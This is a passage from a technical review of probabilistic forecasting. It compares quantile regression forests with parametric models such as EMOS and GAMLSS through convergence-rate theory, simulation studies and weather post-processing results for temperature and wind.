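The nearest-neighbour method, which forecasts with the outcomes of the $k$ most similar past cases, shows where the rate comes from. For $d\ge2$, its excess CRPS is at most a constant times $(k/n)^{2h/d}$ plus a constant divided by $k$. The second term is the same sampling noise as in the example with 100 temperatures, except that only $k$ outcomes contribute. The first is the error from using cases that differ from the new one. If cases are spread evenly over a unit cube, a smaller cube around the new case needs sides of length 0.01 with one covariate, 0.40 with five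 and 0.63 with ten to contain 1% of them. With ten covariates, even the nearest cases are therefore not very similar to the new one. Letting $k$ grow like $n^{2h/(2h+d)}$ balances the two terms and gives the optimal rate.

The table compares the rates for $h=1$.

| What the forecaster knows | Rate of excess CRPS | Reduction with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
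| A correct, smooth parametric model | $n^{-1}$ | 10-fold | 2 times as much |
| Smoothness in 1 covariate | $n^{-2/3}$ | 4.6-fold | 2.8 times |
| Smoothness in 5 covariates | $n^{-2/7}$ | 1.9-fold | 11 times |
| Smoothness in 10 covariates | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1.5-fold | 64 times |

Pic and colleagues prove that no method can do better by using outcomes with only two possible values, 0 and $L$. The shape of the distribution is therefore known, and the only unknown is how the probability of $L$ varies with the covariates, but the rate is just as slow. This supports the conclusion from the example without covariates that a correct link saves far more data than a correct family.

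Knowing less than the full formula can also help. A clinic might know only that waits tend to lengthen as the queue grows, so that the probability of waiting more than 30 minutes never falls. Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and Chatterjee (2025), in *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression*, study cases sorted by a single covariate. If the true CDF moves in only one direction as the covariate increases and the outcomes are bounded, the excess CRPS falls at least as fast as $n^{-2/3}$, even if the distribution sometimes changes abruptly. For CDFs that vary smoothly, with bounded total variation of order $r$, the rate is $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, up to a logarithmic term. Ignoring that term, ten times the data would reduce the excess 6.3-fold for $r=2$, compared with 4.6-fold for $r=1$.

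### How much of this applies to forests

The minimax rate is a worst case. Pic and colleagues prove that nearest neighbours attain it with two or more covariates, and that kernel methods, which average all cases within a certain distance, attain it with any number. They do not prove this for a QRF. *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (2026) proves that the mean squared error of a QRF's quantiles goes to zero, but this and other proofs of consistency do not establish how fast a QRF converges.

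A forest could do worse than the minimax rate. Meinshausen's proof of consistency assumes that every covariate has some chance of being used at each split. In *Revisiting local regression*, Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2026) show that this condition does not guarantee the optimal rate for estimating a mean, because it allows long, thin leaves. Suppose a tree halves a square 20 times and chooses the direction of each cut by coin flip. Ten cuts in each direction produce a square leaf, while 13 in one direction and 7 in the other produce a leaf with the same area that is 64 times as long as it is wide. A division at least this uneven happens 26% of the time. A long, thin leaf includes distant cases and excludes some nearby ones, so it has a larger error than a square leaf with the same number of cases.

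Bettinger and colleagues prove this for trees that choose the direction of a cut independently of its position. Ordinary forests use the outcomes to choose both, so the result does not show that a QRF is slow. A long leaf can even help if the covariate along its length has no effect on the outcome.

A forest can do much better than the worst case when only a few covariates matter. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains the gain with yes-or-no covariates. Twenty of them define more than a million groups of cases, and without further assumptions a forecaster would have to learn about each group separately. If only three covariates matter, the forecaster has to distinguish only eight groups. A tree that finds those three needs enough data for eight groups, plus an extra amount that grows only with the logarithm of the total number of covariates. Nearest-neighbour methods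 don't benefit if they weight all 20 covariates equally when measuring distance.

Gérard Biau proved a related result for continuous covariates in *Analysis of a Random Forests Model* (2010). The rate at which a simplified forest's squared error falls depends only on the number $s$ of covariates that matter. *Best-scored Random Forest Classification* (2019) gives this rate as $n^{-3/(3+4s\ln2)}$. If two out of ten covariates matter, ten times the data reduce the squared error 2.2-fold, compared with 1.5-fold at the worst-case rate for ten covariates. Knowing in advance which two matter would make a 3.2-fold reduction possible. Comparing the two formulas shows that Biau's rate is faster than the worst-case rate whenever fewer than about 54% of the covariates matter.

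Biau's trees split each cell at its midpoint and, as *Sharp Analysis of a Simple Model for Random Forests* (2018) notes, use a second sample to find the covariates that matter. For Breiman's original algorithm, *Consistency of random forests* (2014) proves that with enough data, nearly all splits use informative covariates if the covariates' effects are additive. These results all concern the mean. They make it plausible that a QRF also benefits when few covariates matter, but they do not give its convergence rate in CRPS.

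### Why leaves waste additive structure

A forest can be inefficient even after it has found the right covariates. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, study outcomes of the form

$$
Y=\phi_1(x_1)+\dots+\phi_s(x_s)+\varepsilon .
$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a smooth curve that is not flat everywhere, and the noise has mean zero and constant variance. The trees cut along one covariate at a time and forecast the average outcome in each leaf. They are honest, meaning that separate data determine the cuts and the averages. Tan and colleagues also assume that each leaf is large enough for its expected number of training cases to be at least one.

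Under these conditions, the expected squared error of a tree cannot fall faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$. This is the same rate as for an arbitrary smooth function of $s$ covariates, so the additive form does not improve the tree's rate. A method that fits the $s$ curves separately can reach $n^{-2/3}$, regardless of the number of curves. With five covariates, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by a factor of 4.6 for the additive method and at most about 1.9 for the tree.

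The proof again balances two errors. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error of a tree is at least

$$
\sum_{\text{leaves}}P(\text{leaf})\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid \text{leaf}\bigr)+\frac{\sigma^2\times\text{number of leaves}}{2n},
$$

where $f$ is the sum of the curves. In a leaf with sides of length $w$, the true mean varies by an amount proportional to $w$, so the first term is of order $w^2$. Covering the whole cube takes about $w^{-s}$ leaves, so the second term is of order $w^{-s}/n$. The two terms balance when $w$ is about $n^{-1/(s+2)}$, which gives the rate.

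Suppose that five covariates have additive effects on the waiting time at a clinic, among them the length of the queue and the hour of arrival. A tree that divides each covariate into ten intervals needs $10^5$ leaves, so 100,000 patients would give it an average of one patient per leaf. An additive model with the same intervals needs 50 effects and has about 10,000 patients for each interval. Data from patients who arrived at 9 a.m. can help it estimate how a queue of six people affects the wait at 9 p.m. Once a tree has separated morning from evening, its evening predictions don't use those patients.

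The bound holds even for a tree with the best possible cuts, so the way a tree chooses its cuts doesn't explain the slow rate. The bound also extends from means to distributions. The difference between the means of two distributions is the integral of the difference between their CDFs. If all outcomes lie in an interval of length $L$, the excess CRPS is therefore at least the squared error of the mean divided by $L$. So the slow rate also applies when an honest tree forecasts with the outcomes in a leaf and is scored by the CRPS.

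The bound applies to single trees. A forest averages trees with different boundaries, so a patient just outside the relevant leaf in one tree may be inside the corresponding leaf in another, which recovers some of the lost information. Tan and colleagues found in simulations that forests improved faster than single trees but still much more slowly than the best rate for additive models. Nobody has shown how much of the gap a forest can close.

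Other patterns suit forests better. In *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, Vu and Watson (2026) prove what they believe is the first optimal rate for a forest with ordinary greedy splits. The rate holds for functions where a limited number of further splits always removes a fixed share of the main remaining variation. These include functions whose patterns differ between regions, as long as the broad differences between regions are large enough to guide the first splits. The class excludes sparse additive functions. A forest should therefore perform best relative to a GAMLSS model when the effect of one covariate depends strongly on the others, and worst when the effects add up on the scale of the outcome.

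### When the parametric model is wrong

If the parametric model is wrong, its excess score levels off at the approximation error. A consistent flexible learner's excess score keeps falling toward zero, so with enough data it achieves a lower score than the parametric model. How much data it needs depends on the size of the approximation error.

As a toy example, suppose the excess CRPS is $0.01+1/n$ for a slightly wrong parametric model and $0.5\,n^{-0.4}$ for a flexible learner. The exponent 0.4 comes from the worst-case rate for three covariates and $h=1$. The other numbers are invented.

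| Training cases | Parametric model | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0126 |
| 17,500 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |

The curves cross near $n=17{,}500$. Below that point, the wrong parametric model forecasts better, except with three cases or fewer. The crossing point is very sensitive to the assumptions. It would be about 3,000 cases with a floor of 0.02 and about 100,000 with a floor of 0.005. The flexible learner would overtake the parametric model after about 180 cases if it had the rate for one covariate, but only after more than 15 billion if it had the rate for ten. The constant 0.5 would also change with the number of covariates, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a rule for choosing a method.

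The height of the floor depends on what is wrong with the model. If outcomes follow a logistic distribution and the forecast is a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, the excess CRPS is only about 0.0008 standard deviations. A logistic forecast whose mean is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation has an excess of about 0.019, more than 20 times as much. The difference is smaller on the log score, where the excess is 0.014 for the normal forecast and about 0.03 for the one with the wrong mean. For a forecaster judged on the CRPS, a wrong link function or missing covariates are therefore a greater concern than moderately heavy tails.

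Because nobody knows the floor in advance, the practical solution is to fit both kinds of model and compare them on held-back data. Dombry and Zaoui show that this is fairly safe. If a forecaster picks the model with the best CRPS on $N$ validation cases from $M$ fitted models, its expected CRPS exceeds that of the best model by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(2M)/N}$. The constant again depends on the tails of the outcomes and forecasts. Choosing among 100 models instead of two only about doubles the bound. The result covers forests and nearest neighbours as well as parametric models, but it assumes independent cases, which are rare in a time series.

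### What a wrong model converges to

As the training set grows, the coefficients of a wrong model still converge, but to values that depend on the score used for fitting. Maximum likelihood converges to the distribution in the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and minimum CRPS to the one whose CDF has the smallest integrated squared distance from the true CDF. If the model is correct, both distances are zero at the true coefficients, so the choice of score hardly matters, as Wessel and colleagues note.

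Suppose that a temperature forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C on 90% of days and 5 °C on the remaining 10%, when a front passes. The forecaster has no covariate that identifies the fronts and uses a single normal distribution with the correct mean. With unlimited data, the two ways of fitting its standard deviation give these results:

| Fitted by | Standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
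|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.84 °C | 0.891 °C | 2.03 |
| Minimum CRPS | 1.17 °C | 0.855 °C | 2.32 |

The rare large errors widen the maximum likelihood fit much more than the minimum CRPS fit, and each fit does better on the score it was fitted to optimize. The expected CRPS of the true distribution is 0.851 °C. The floor, which is the excess over that value, is about 0.003 °C after fitting by minimum CRPS and 0.040 °C after maximum likelihood. The two fits differ by about 4% in CRPS, compared with less than 1% for the two EMOS fits in the Pacific Northwest.

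A wrong form can also increase the estimation error. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that this error, measured from the best distribution in the family, becomes $d_{\text{eff}}/(2n)$ instead of $p/(2n)$. The effective number of parameters $d_{\text{eff}}$ depends on how much the slope of the log score varies from case to case, relative to its curvature at the best coefficients. For a correct model it equals $p$. Fitting a two-parameter normal distribution to outcomes that follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives $d_{\text{eff}} = 5$, so estimating the two parameters adds as much error as estimating five in a correct model.

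Mourtada and Gaïffas propose a method that avoids this increase by allowing forecasts outside the chosen family. For linear regression with normal errors of known variance, and under some conditions on the covariates, the method's excess over the best model in the family is at most about $p/n$, even if the model is wrong. This bound is relative to the best model in the family, so it does not remove the floor.

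Fitting a model with the score used to evaluate its forecasts is usually sensible, but it only helps if the model is flexible enough to improve in the way the score rewards (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020, *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*). In their simulations of financial returns, fitting a wrong model specifically for large losses clearly improved its forecasts of those losses. When they fixed the model's mean at zero, most of the gain disappeared because the forecast distribution could no longer shift towards the losses.

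## Experiments on simulated data

A simulation can estimate the scores that two methods would reach with, say, 500 training cases, whereas theory usually gives only rates and worst cases. The experimenter chooses a true distribution, draws training cases from it, fits each method, scores the forecasts on fresh cases, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Because the true distribution is known, the experimenter can fit a parametric model of the same form and calculate each method's excess score by subtracting the score of the true distribution. With field data, the true distribution is unknown, so nobody can prove that a parametric model is correctly specified or measure its excess score. Repeating the simulation also averages out chance variation, which is impossible with a single year of temperatures.

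### The value of knowing the family

In *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) generated outcomes by adding two standard normal covariates and standard normal noise. They compared a normal GAMLSS model, which is correctly specified, with linear quantile regression, which assumes no distribution family, but did not test QRF. They ran the experiment 10,000 times with 50 training cases and 50 test cases, and another 10,000 times with 500 of each.

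The true quantiles have an expected pinball loss of 0.103 at the 5% and 95% levels and 0.399 at the median. Subtracting these values from the reported losses gives the excess:

| Training cases | Quantile level | GAMLSS | Linear quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.0115 | 0.0173 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.0142 | 0.0195 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.0111 | 0.0167 |
| 500 | 5% | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
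| 500 | 95% | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |

GAMLSS did better throughout, but its lead at the 5% level shrank from 0.0058 to 0.0007. Tyralis and Papacharalampous conclude that non-parametric methods improve faster as samples grow. This is true of the raw scores, but not of the proportional reduction in excess. At the 5% level, the excess fell 15-fold for GAMLSS and 12-fold for quantile regression, so the ratio of quantile regression's excess to that of GAMLSS rose from 1.5 to 1.8. The lead narrowed because the excess of both methods was shrinking roughly as $1/n$.

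Quantile regression performed about as well as GAMLSS because the true quantiles are linear in the covariates. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of knowing the distribution family, which was small. The experiment also shows that even a correct model can give overconfident forecasts when data are scarce. With 50 training cases, the 90% intervals covered 85% of new outcomes for GAMLSS and 84% for quantile regression. With 500 cases, both covered almost 90%.

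### The right family without the right link

In *Treeffuser*, Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues (2024) ran a test in which the distribution family was known but the link was not. Their method, also called Treeffuser, assumes no family and uses boosted trees to turn random noise step by step into draws from the forecast distribution. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation on normal outcomes whose mean was a linear function of 1, 5, 10 or 20 covariates, with 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases.

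Three of the four methods it was compared with assumed a normal distribution, which was the correct family. A deep ensemble combines several neural networks that each forecast a mean and a standard deviation. NGBoost forecasts the same two parameters with boosted trees. IBUG centers a normal distribution on the prediction of boosted trees and estimates the distribution's spread from similar training cases. The fourth method forecast quantiles with boosted trees and assumed no family. This test also did not include QRF. The table shows the CRPS with 20 covariates.

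| Cases | Deep ensemble | NGBoost | IBUG | Treeffuser | Quantile trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.427 | 0.449 | 0.515 | 0.463 | 0.587 |
| 500 | 0.369 | 0.482 | 0.431 | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| 1,000 | 0.340 | 0.411 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.427 |
| 5,000 | 0.321 | 0.390 | 0.386 | 0.369 | 0.380 |

The deep ensemble had the best score in all 16 combinations of sample size and number of covariates. NGBoost assumed the same family, but Treeffuser beat it in nine combinations and tied with it in one. Assuming the correct family probably helped NGBoost little because its trees have to approximate a straight-line link with steps, while a neural network can represent one easily.

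Beltran-Velez and colleagues call the three normal methods oracles, but none of them is a linear regression, which would have been the correct parametric model. With the stated noise variance of 1, even the true distribution would have an expected CRPS of 0.56, so the reported scores must be on some other scale. They can therefore be used only to rank the methods, not to calculate excess scores.

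### A true model, a simplified one and a forest

Weinhold, Schmid and colleagues (2019) included both the correct model and a wrong one in *A Random Forest Approach for Modeling Bounded Outcomes*. Their outcomes lie between 0 and 1, like the share of households with insurance, and follow a beta distribution. The mean depends on four yes-or-no covariates, both individually and through four interactions. They varied the average outcome (0.5 or 0.8), the amount of noise (three levels) and the total number of covariates (4, 10, 100 or 200, only four of which affect the outcome). They repeated each of the 24 scenarios 100 times, with 500 training cases and 500 test cases.

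The study compared the true beta regression with a version that left out the interactions but included every available covariate, and with a "beta forest", which chooses splits by the likelihood of the beta distribution and puts a beta distribution around its predicted mean. The three ordinary forests in the study assume normal errors on the original or a transformed scale. Unlike a QRF, none of these four forests reuses past outcomes.

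The true model had the best log score in every scenario. With 4 or 10 covariates, the simplified model scored about as well as the beta forest, but with 100 or 200 it scored much worse. With 100 covariates and the most noise, its total log score over the test set was 47.3 worse than the forest's, or 0.095 per case.

The missing interactions explain little of this. In the scenarios with an average outcome of 0.5, the coefficients imply that the interactions account for only about 9% of the variation in the linear predictor. Estimation error explains much more. The simplified model has 102 parameters (100 slopes, an intercept and a precision parameter), so the approximation $p/(2n)$ gives an expected excess of 0.102 per case. The true model has only ten parameters, and an expected excess of 0.01, because Weinhold and colleagues built into it which covariates matter and how they interact.

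The larger scenarios did not include the model that would most interest a forecaster with subject knowledge, one with no interactions and only the four right covariates. Its score would not depend on how many useless covariates were in the dataset. When the dataset had only those four covariates, this model roughly matched the forest, and the forest's score got worse as useless covariates were added. So this model, though slightly wrong, would probably have beaten the forest in the scenarios with 100 and 200 covariates.

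### Simulations that include a QRF

Li, Bondell and Reich (2019), in *Deep Distribution Regression*, tested a QRF with 500 trees in four scenarios. For each, they drew 100 datasets with 6,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

| Scenario | Covariates | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, normal | Normal, with a linear mean and a linear logarithm of the standard deviation |
| 2 | 10, uniform | Equal mixture of two normals whose means are different curved functions of the covariates |
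| 3 | 1, uniform | Equal mixture of two normals around different sine curves |
| 4 | 10, uniform | A curved function of five covariates plus skewed noise |

The main alternative to the QRF was a neural network that divides the range of the outcome into bins and estimates the probability of each. When Li and colleagues trained the network on the cumulative probabilities at the boundaries between bins, it outperformed the QRF in all four scenarios. People recommend QRFs for distributions like the mixtures, so a forest is evidently not the best flexible learner for every irregular distribution.

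The first scenario is hard for a QRF in a different way, because the standard deviation varies widely and the forest's splitting rule uses only means. With typical coefficients, the standard deviation becomes about 4.5 times as large when its linear predictor rises by one standard deviation. A GAMLSS model with two linear equations would be correctly specified. It has 12 coefficients, so with 6,000 cases its expected excess log score would be about 0.001. Li and colleagues did not include such a model, so their experiment shows that a QRF can lose on linear normal data, but not how much worse it would do than the correct model.

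More recent simulations have the same gap. Shi, Shepherd and Li (2026), in *Wilcoxon Random Forests for Robust Distributional Prediction*, compared a QRF with a forest that replaces the outcomes in each group with their ranks before choosing a split. For the six clinic patients who waited 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 20 minutes, the ordinary rule isolates the longest wait. The rank-based rule cuts in the middle, because that reduces the squared deviations of the ranks 1 to 6 by 13.5, while isolating the last patient reduces them by only 7.5. The two forests performed about equally when the errors were symmetric with constant spread, but the rank-based forest gave better quantiles and calibration when outcomes were skewed or their spread varied.

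*Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) uses normal errors with constant spread, but only to compare forests with different settings. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) also compares a QRF with other forests, for quantiles above the 80% level. None of these studies compares a QRF with a correctly specified parametric model. The simulation evidence that such a model would outperform the QRF is therefore indirect and comes from experiments with other forests, other flexible learners and linear quantile regression.

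### What noise does to the comparison

It is tempting to think that noise always favours the parametric model, because a flexible method will fit the noise. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$
\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)},
$$

where $f(X)$ is the true mean and $\varepsilon$ the noise. At a ratio of 1, the covariates explain half of the variance in the outcome.

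A toy example with 500 training cases and a true mean that is linear in 5 covariates shows why the simple view fails. If the covariates are normally distributed, least squares with $p$ slopes and $n$ training cases adds a squared error of about $p/(n-p-1)$ times the noise variance. For the forest, we assume invented values of 5% of the signal variance for the approximation error and 5% of the noise variance for the estimation error. The table gives the excess squared error as a percentage of the noise variance.

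| SNR | Linear, the 5 right covariates | Linear, those 5 and 95 useless ones | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | 1% | 25% | 35% |

The small linear model always performs best. Its lead over the forest is largest when there is little noise, because the forest's rough approximation of a straight line then matters most. The large linear model also has the correct form, but it performs worse than the forest unless the signal-to-noise ratio is above 4. This pattern is consistent with the results of Weinhold and colleagues, in which the forest's advantage over the regression with many useless covariates was greater when the outcomes were noisier.

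*Local Linear Forests* (2018) compares several methods over 50 runs. The lasso, a linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, had the lowest error of all the methods, including a random forest, when the true function was a simple linear one, while local linear regression did best when it was a polynomial.

A forest can cope with noise because its randomness acts like shrinkage, according to Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*. They show the effect with linear models, where the algebra is simple. Fit many least-squares regressions, each with $m$ of the $p$ covariates chosen at random, and average the coefficients, counting a coefficient as zero when its covariate is absent. If the covariates are orthogonal, each coefficient has the same estimate whenever it is present, which is in a share $m/p$ of the regressions. The average is therefore

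$$
\hat\beta_{\text{average}}=\frac mp\,\hat\beta_{\text{least squares}} .
$$

Multiplying an unbiased estimate of a coefficient $\beta$ by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1 changes its expected squared error from its variance $v$ to $c^2v+(1-c)^2\beta^2$. With $\beta=1$ and $c=1/3$, the share of covariates that many forests consider at each split, this shrinkage reduces the error from 2 to 0.67 when the data are noisy ($v=2$) but raises it from 0.1 to 0.46 when they are clean ($v=0.1$).

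Because trees have no coefficients, Mentch and Zhou rely on simulation to study forests. They measured degrees of freedom, or how strongly the fitted values follow the noise in the training outcomes. Trees of a given size had fewer degrees of freedom when each split had fewer candidate covariates. They then compared ordinary forests with bagging, in which every covariate is a candidate at every split. The comparison covered ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6, with 500 repetitions each. Forests did better at low ratios, but bagging eventually overtook them as the ratio rose. The best number of candidates per split also grew with the ratio. On 15 real datasets, adding noise to the outcomes generally improved the performance of forests relative to bagging.

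Linear models can benefit from the same randomness. Mentch and Zhou fitted linear regressions to bootstrap samples, choosing each new covariate from a random third of those available, and averaged the results. This method beat the lasso at every noise level with 100 cases and 10 covariates and with 500 cases and 100 covariates, but the lasso and a variant of it did well with 1,000 covariates. Regularisation therefore helps more when the data are noisier, in both forests and linear models. Forests have some regularisation by default, but the forecaster has to add it to a parametric model by limiting the covariates or using a penalty.

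Forests' performance depends on the covariates as well as the signal-to-noise ratio. *When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) varied the covariates while holding the ratio at a moderate level. Forests tended to beat bagging when covariates were correlated and to lose when many were irrelevant. At low ratios, irrelevant covariates can instead help forests. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) describes experiments in which adding pure noise covariates made them more accurate. One would expect both results from extra shrinkage, which helps when estimation error dominates and hurts when approximation error does. *Lassoed Forests* (2025) similarly finds that an ordinary forest does better than one that uses the lasso to select among its trees when the ratio is low, and worse when it is high.

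All these noise experiments measure the squared error of a predicted mean. A QRF with the same trees has the same mean, so the results should apply to the centre of its forecast, but the experiments do not test its spread or tails.

### The experimenter chooses the truth

The distribution used to simulate data can strongly affect which method performs best. In experiments by Beltran-Velez and colleagues, the deep ensemble beat Treeffuser in all 16 simulations with linear normal data, but Treeffuser had the lower CRPS on nine of ten real datasets. Someone who saw only the simulations would have picked the worse method for most of the real datasets.

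A simulation study can unintentionally favour one method. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* covers studies that forecast the time until an event, such as death or relapse. In many of them, the standard regression model failed to converge because there were too many covariates for the sample. A statistician with such data would normally select covariates or add a penalty, so these studies tested the regression in a form that few people would use. The simplified beta regression with 200 covariates had the same disadvantage. Conversely, data simulated from few covariates, without interactions, favour a simple model.

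The review describes how Austin and colleagues compared six methods on six kinds of simulated data, generating each kind from one of the methods so that every method had data that suited it. To compare a QRF with a GAMLSS model this way, a forecaster could fit both to the same real dataset, draw new outcomes from each fitted model, and score both methods on both sets. The useful result would be how much worse each method scores than the other on data drawn from the other's fitted model. If GAMLSS does only slightly worse on data from the forest, but the forest does much worse on data from GAMLSS, then GAMLSS is the safer choice for that dataset, unless the real outcomes have features that neither fitted model reproduces.

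## Temperature and wind forecasts

Meteorologists have compared QRFs directly with parametric models, using long records from hundreds of stations. Their covariates are unusually good because they come from a model of the atmosphere that has already done most of the forecasting.

### Why weather services correct their models

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Its errors at a given place tend to repeat. In the German temperature data of Rasp and Lerch, for example, one cell measures about 35 by 55 km, so a single temperature represents both valleys and hilltops. The forecasts in an ensemble also tend to span too narrow a range. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) examined a German weather service ensemble whose range contained only 48%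 of observed gusts, when it should have contained about 90%.

Weather services adjust new forecasts by comparing past forecasts with what happened, a step called post-processing. Wessel and colleagues describe EMOS as well established in operational systems. AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, need the same correction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI ensemble alongside its physical one since July 2025, and Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that both ensembles had too little spread. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies EMOS separately to a physical and an AI ensemble before combining them.

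Post-processing is a good test of statistical methods because they all start from the same strong covariate, the ensemble mean. The mean is already a forecast of the outcome, so a method only has to learn the forecast's errors. The ensemble's spread can be much less informative; its correlation with the forecast error was only 0.15 in Rasp and Lerch's test data.

Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the extra covariates requires fitting both EMOS and a QRF twice, once with only forecasts of the target variable and once with all covariates. Three studies from 2016 to 2021 each fitted three of these four combinations, and together they cover all four.

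### Three comparisons of EMOS and QRF

Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, were the first to use a QRF for post-processing. They used a 35-member ensemble's forecasts of temperature and wind speed, 3 to 54 hours ahead, at 87 French stations from 2011 to 2014. Their smaller forest had 11 covariates: the month and ten summaries of the forecasts for the target variable. The larger one had more than 40, including humidity, cloud, rain, snow and radiation. They did not try EMOS with the extra covariates.

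Rasp and Lerch forecast temperature two days ahead at German stations. They trained every method once on 2015 alone and once on 2007–2015, and tested it on about 182,000 forecasts for 2016. Schulz and Lerch forecast wind gusts up to 21 hours ahead at 175 German stations. They trained their methods on data from December 2010 through 2015 and also tested them on 2016. Neither study included a forest whose only covariates were forecasts of the target variable, but both included boosted EMOS, a version of EMOS with extra covariates.

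Boosted EMOS starts with all coefficients at zero. At each step, the algorithm finds the covariate that would improve the fit most and changes only that covariate's coefficient, by a small amount. It stops when further improvement no longer justifies the added complexity, leaving many coefficients at zero. The formulas for the location and the logarithm of the scale remain linear, so boosted EMOS can use many covariates but cannot learn nonlinear effects or interactions.

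The table shows selected scores, in °C for temperature and m/s for wind. Scores are comparable only within the same study and variable. The two scores for the French data are for Lyon and Paris-Orly airports. The two scores for the German temperatures are for one and nine years of training data.

| Study | Method | Family | Covariates | Training data | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taillardat and colleagues, temperature, 36 hours ahead | EMOS | Normal | Temperature forecasts | 4 years, per station | 0.804, 0.694 |
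| | QRF | None | Temperature forecasts, month | 4 years, per station | 0.828, 0.703 |
| | QRF | None | Same, plus other weather variables | 4 years, per station | 0.790, 0.671 |
| Taillardat and colleagues, wind speed, 24 hours ahead | EMOS | Truncated normal for the square root | Wind forecasts | 1 year, per station | 0.765, 0.630 |
| | QRF | None | Wind forecasts, month | 4 years, per station | 0.759, 0.656 |
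| | QRF | None | Same, plus other weather variables | 4 years, per station | 0.735, 0.613 |
| Rasp and Lerch, temperature | EMOS | Normal | Temperature forecasts | 1 or 9 years, per station | 0.90, 0.90 |
| | Boosted EMOS | Normal | Same, plus other weather variables | 1 or 9 years, per station | 0.85, 0.80 |
| | QRF | None | Same, plus other weather variables | 1 or 9 years, per station | 0.95, 0.81 |
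| | Linear network | Normal | Same, plus other weather variables and station | 1 or 9 years, all stations | 0.88, 0.87 |
| | Neural network | Normal | Same, plus other weather variables and station | 1 or 9 years, all stations | 0.82, 0.78 |
| Schulz and Lerch, wind gusts | EMOS | Truncated logistic | Gust forecasts | 5 years, per station | 0.95 |
| | Isotonic regression | None | Gust forecasts | 5 years, per station | 0.98 |
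| | Boosted EMOS | Truncated logistic | Same, plus other weather variables and season | 5 years, per station | 0.88 |
| | QRF | None | Same, plus other weather variables and season | 5 years, per station | 0.87 |
| | Neural network | Truncated logistic | Same, plus other weather variables, season and station | 5 years, all stations | 0.84 |
| | Quantile network | None | Same, plus other weather variables, season and station | 5 years, all stations | 0.84 |

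Plain EMOS, the simplest correction, brought most of the improvement. The raw ensembles had a CRPS of 1.22 for temperature at Lyon, 1.16 for the German temperatures and 1.33 for the gusts. EMOS lowered these scores by 22% to 34%, and the best method in each case improved on EMOS by a further 2% to 13%.

### How much the extra covariates contributed

For French temperatures, not assuming a fixed family of distributions did not improve the forecasts on its own. At the two airports, the smaller forest's CRPS was 1% to 3% higher than EMOS's, and Taillardat and colleagues found the two methods very similar across all stations. Adding the other weather variables lowered the forest's CRPS by about 5% at both airports. The larger forest therefore outperformed EMOS because it used information that EMOS did not have.

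For German temperatures, a parametric model seems able to use such information as well as a forest can. With nine years of data, the extra covariates lowered the CRPS of EMOS from 0.90 to 0.80, slightly below the forest's 0.81. Part of that gain may come from the different link function and fitting method of boosted EMOS. For wind gusts, the extra covariates improved EMOS by 7%, from 0.95 to 0.88, and the forest was only 1% better.

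Schulz and Lerch also tested the differences separately for each station and forecast hour. The forest was significantly better than boosted EMOS in 35% of these cases and significantly worse in 33%. Each method used the set of covariates that suited it. Boosted EMOS had the mean and standard deviation of every weather variable, whereas for variables other than gusts the forest had only the means. Adding the other standard deviations made the forest's forecasts worse and too wide. Schulz and Lerch suspect that with so many weak covariates, some splits had only irrelevant candidates.

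*Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) gives a cleaner estimate of what covariates contribute, because all its models use the truncated logistic family and linear formulas. They forecast gusts 12 hours ahead at German stations, with training data from 2010–2020 and test data from 2021–2023. EMOS with gust forecasts alone had a CRPS of 0.972. Boosted EMOS with 55 weather variables reduced this to 0.928, and adding averages over the area around each station reduced it to 0.878, a total gain of almost 10% without a flexible learner. The averages helped particularly at several North Sea coast stations, where the 55 local variables alone had not improved on EMOS.

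Most of the useful covariates make physical sense. In the French quantile regression forests, forecasts of infrared radiation mattered more than forecasts of visible light for temperatures at 3 a.m., and less at noon. For German gusts, predicted sunlight at the ground was useful in the evening, when the surface cools, turbulence weakens and the raw ensemble's errors increase.

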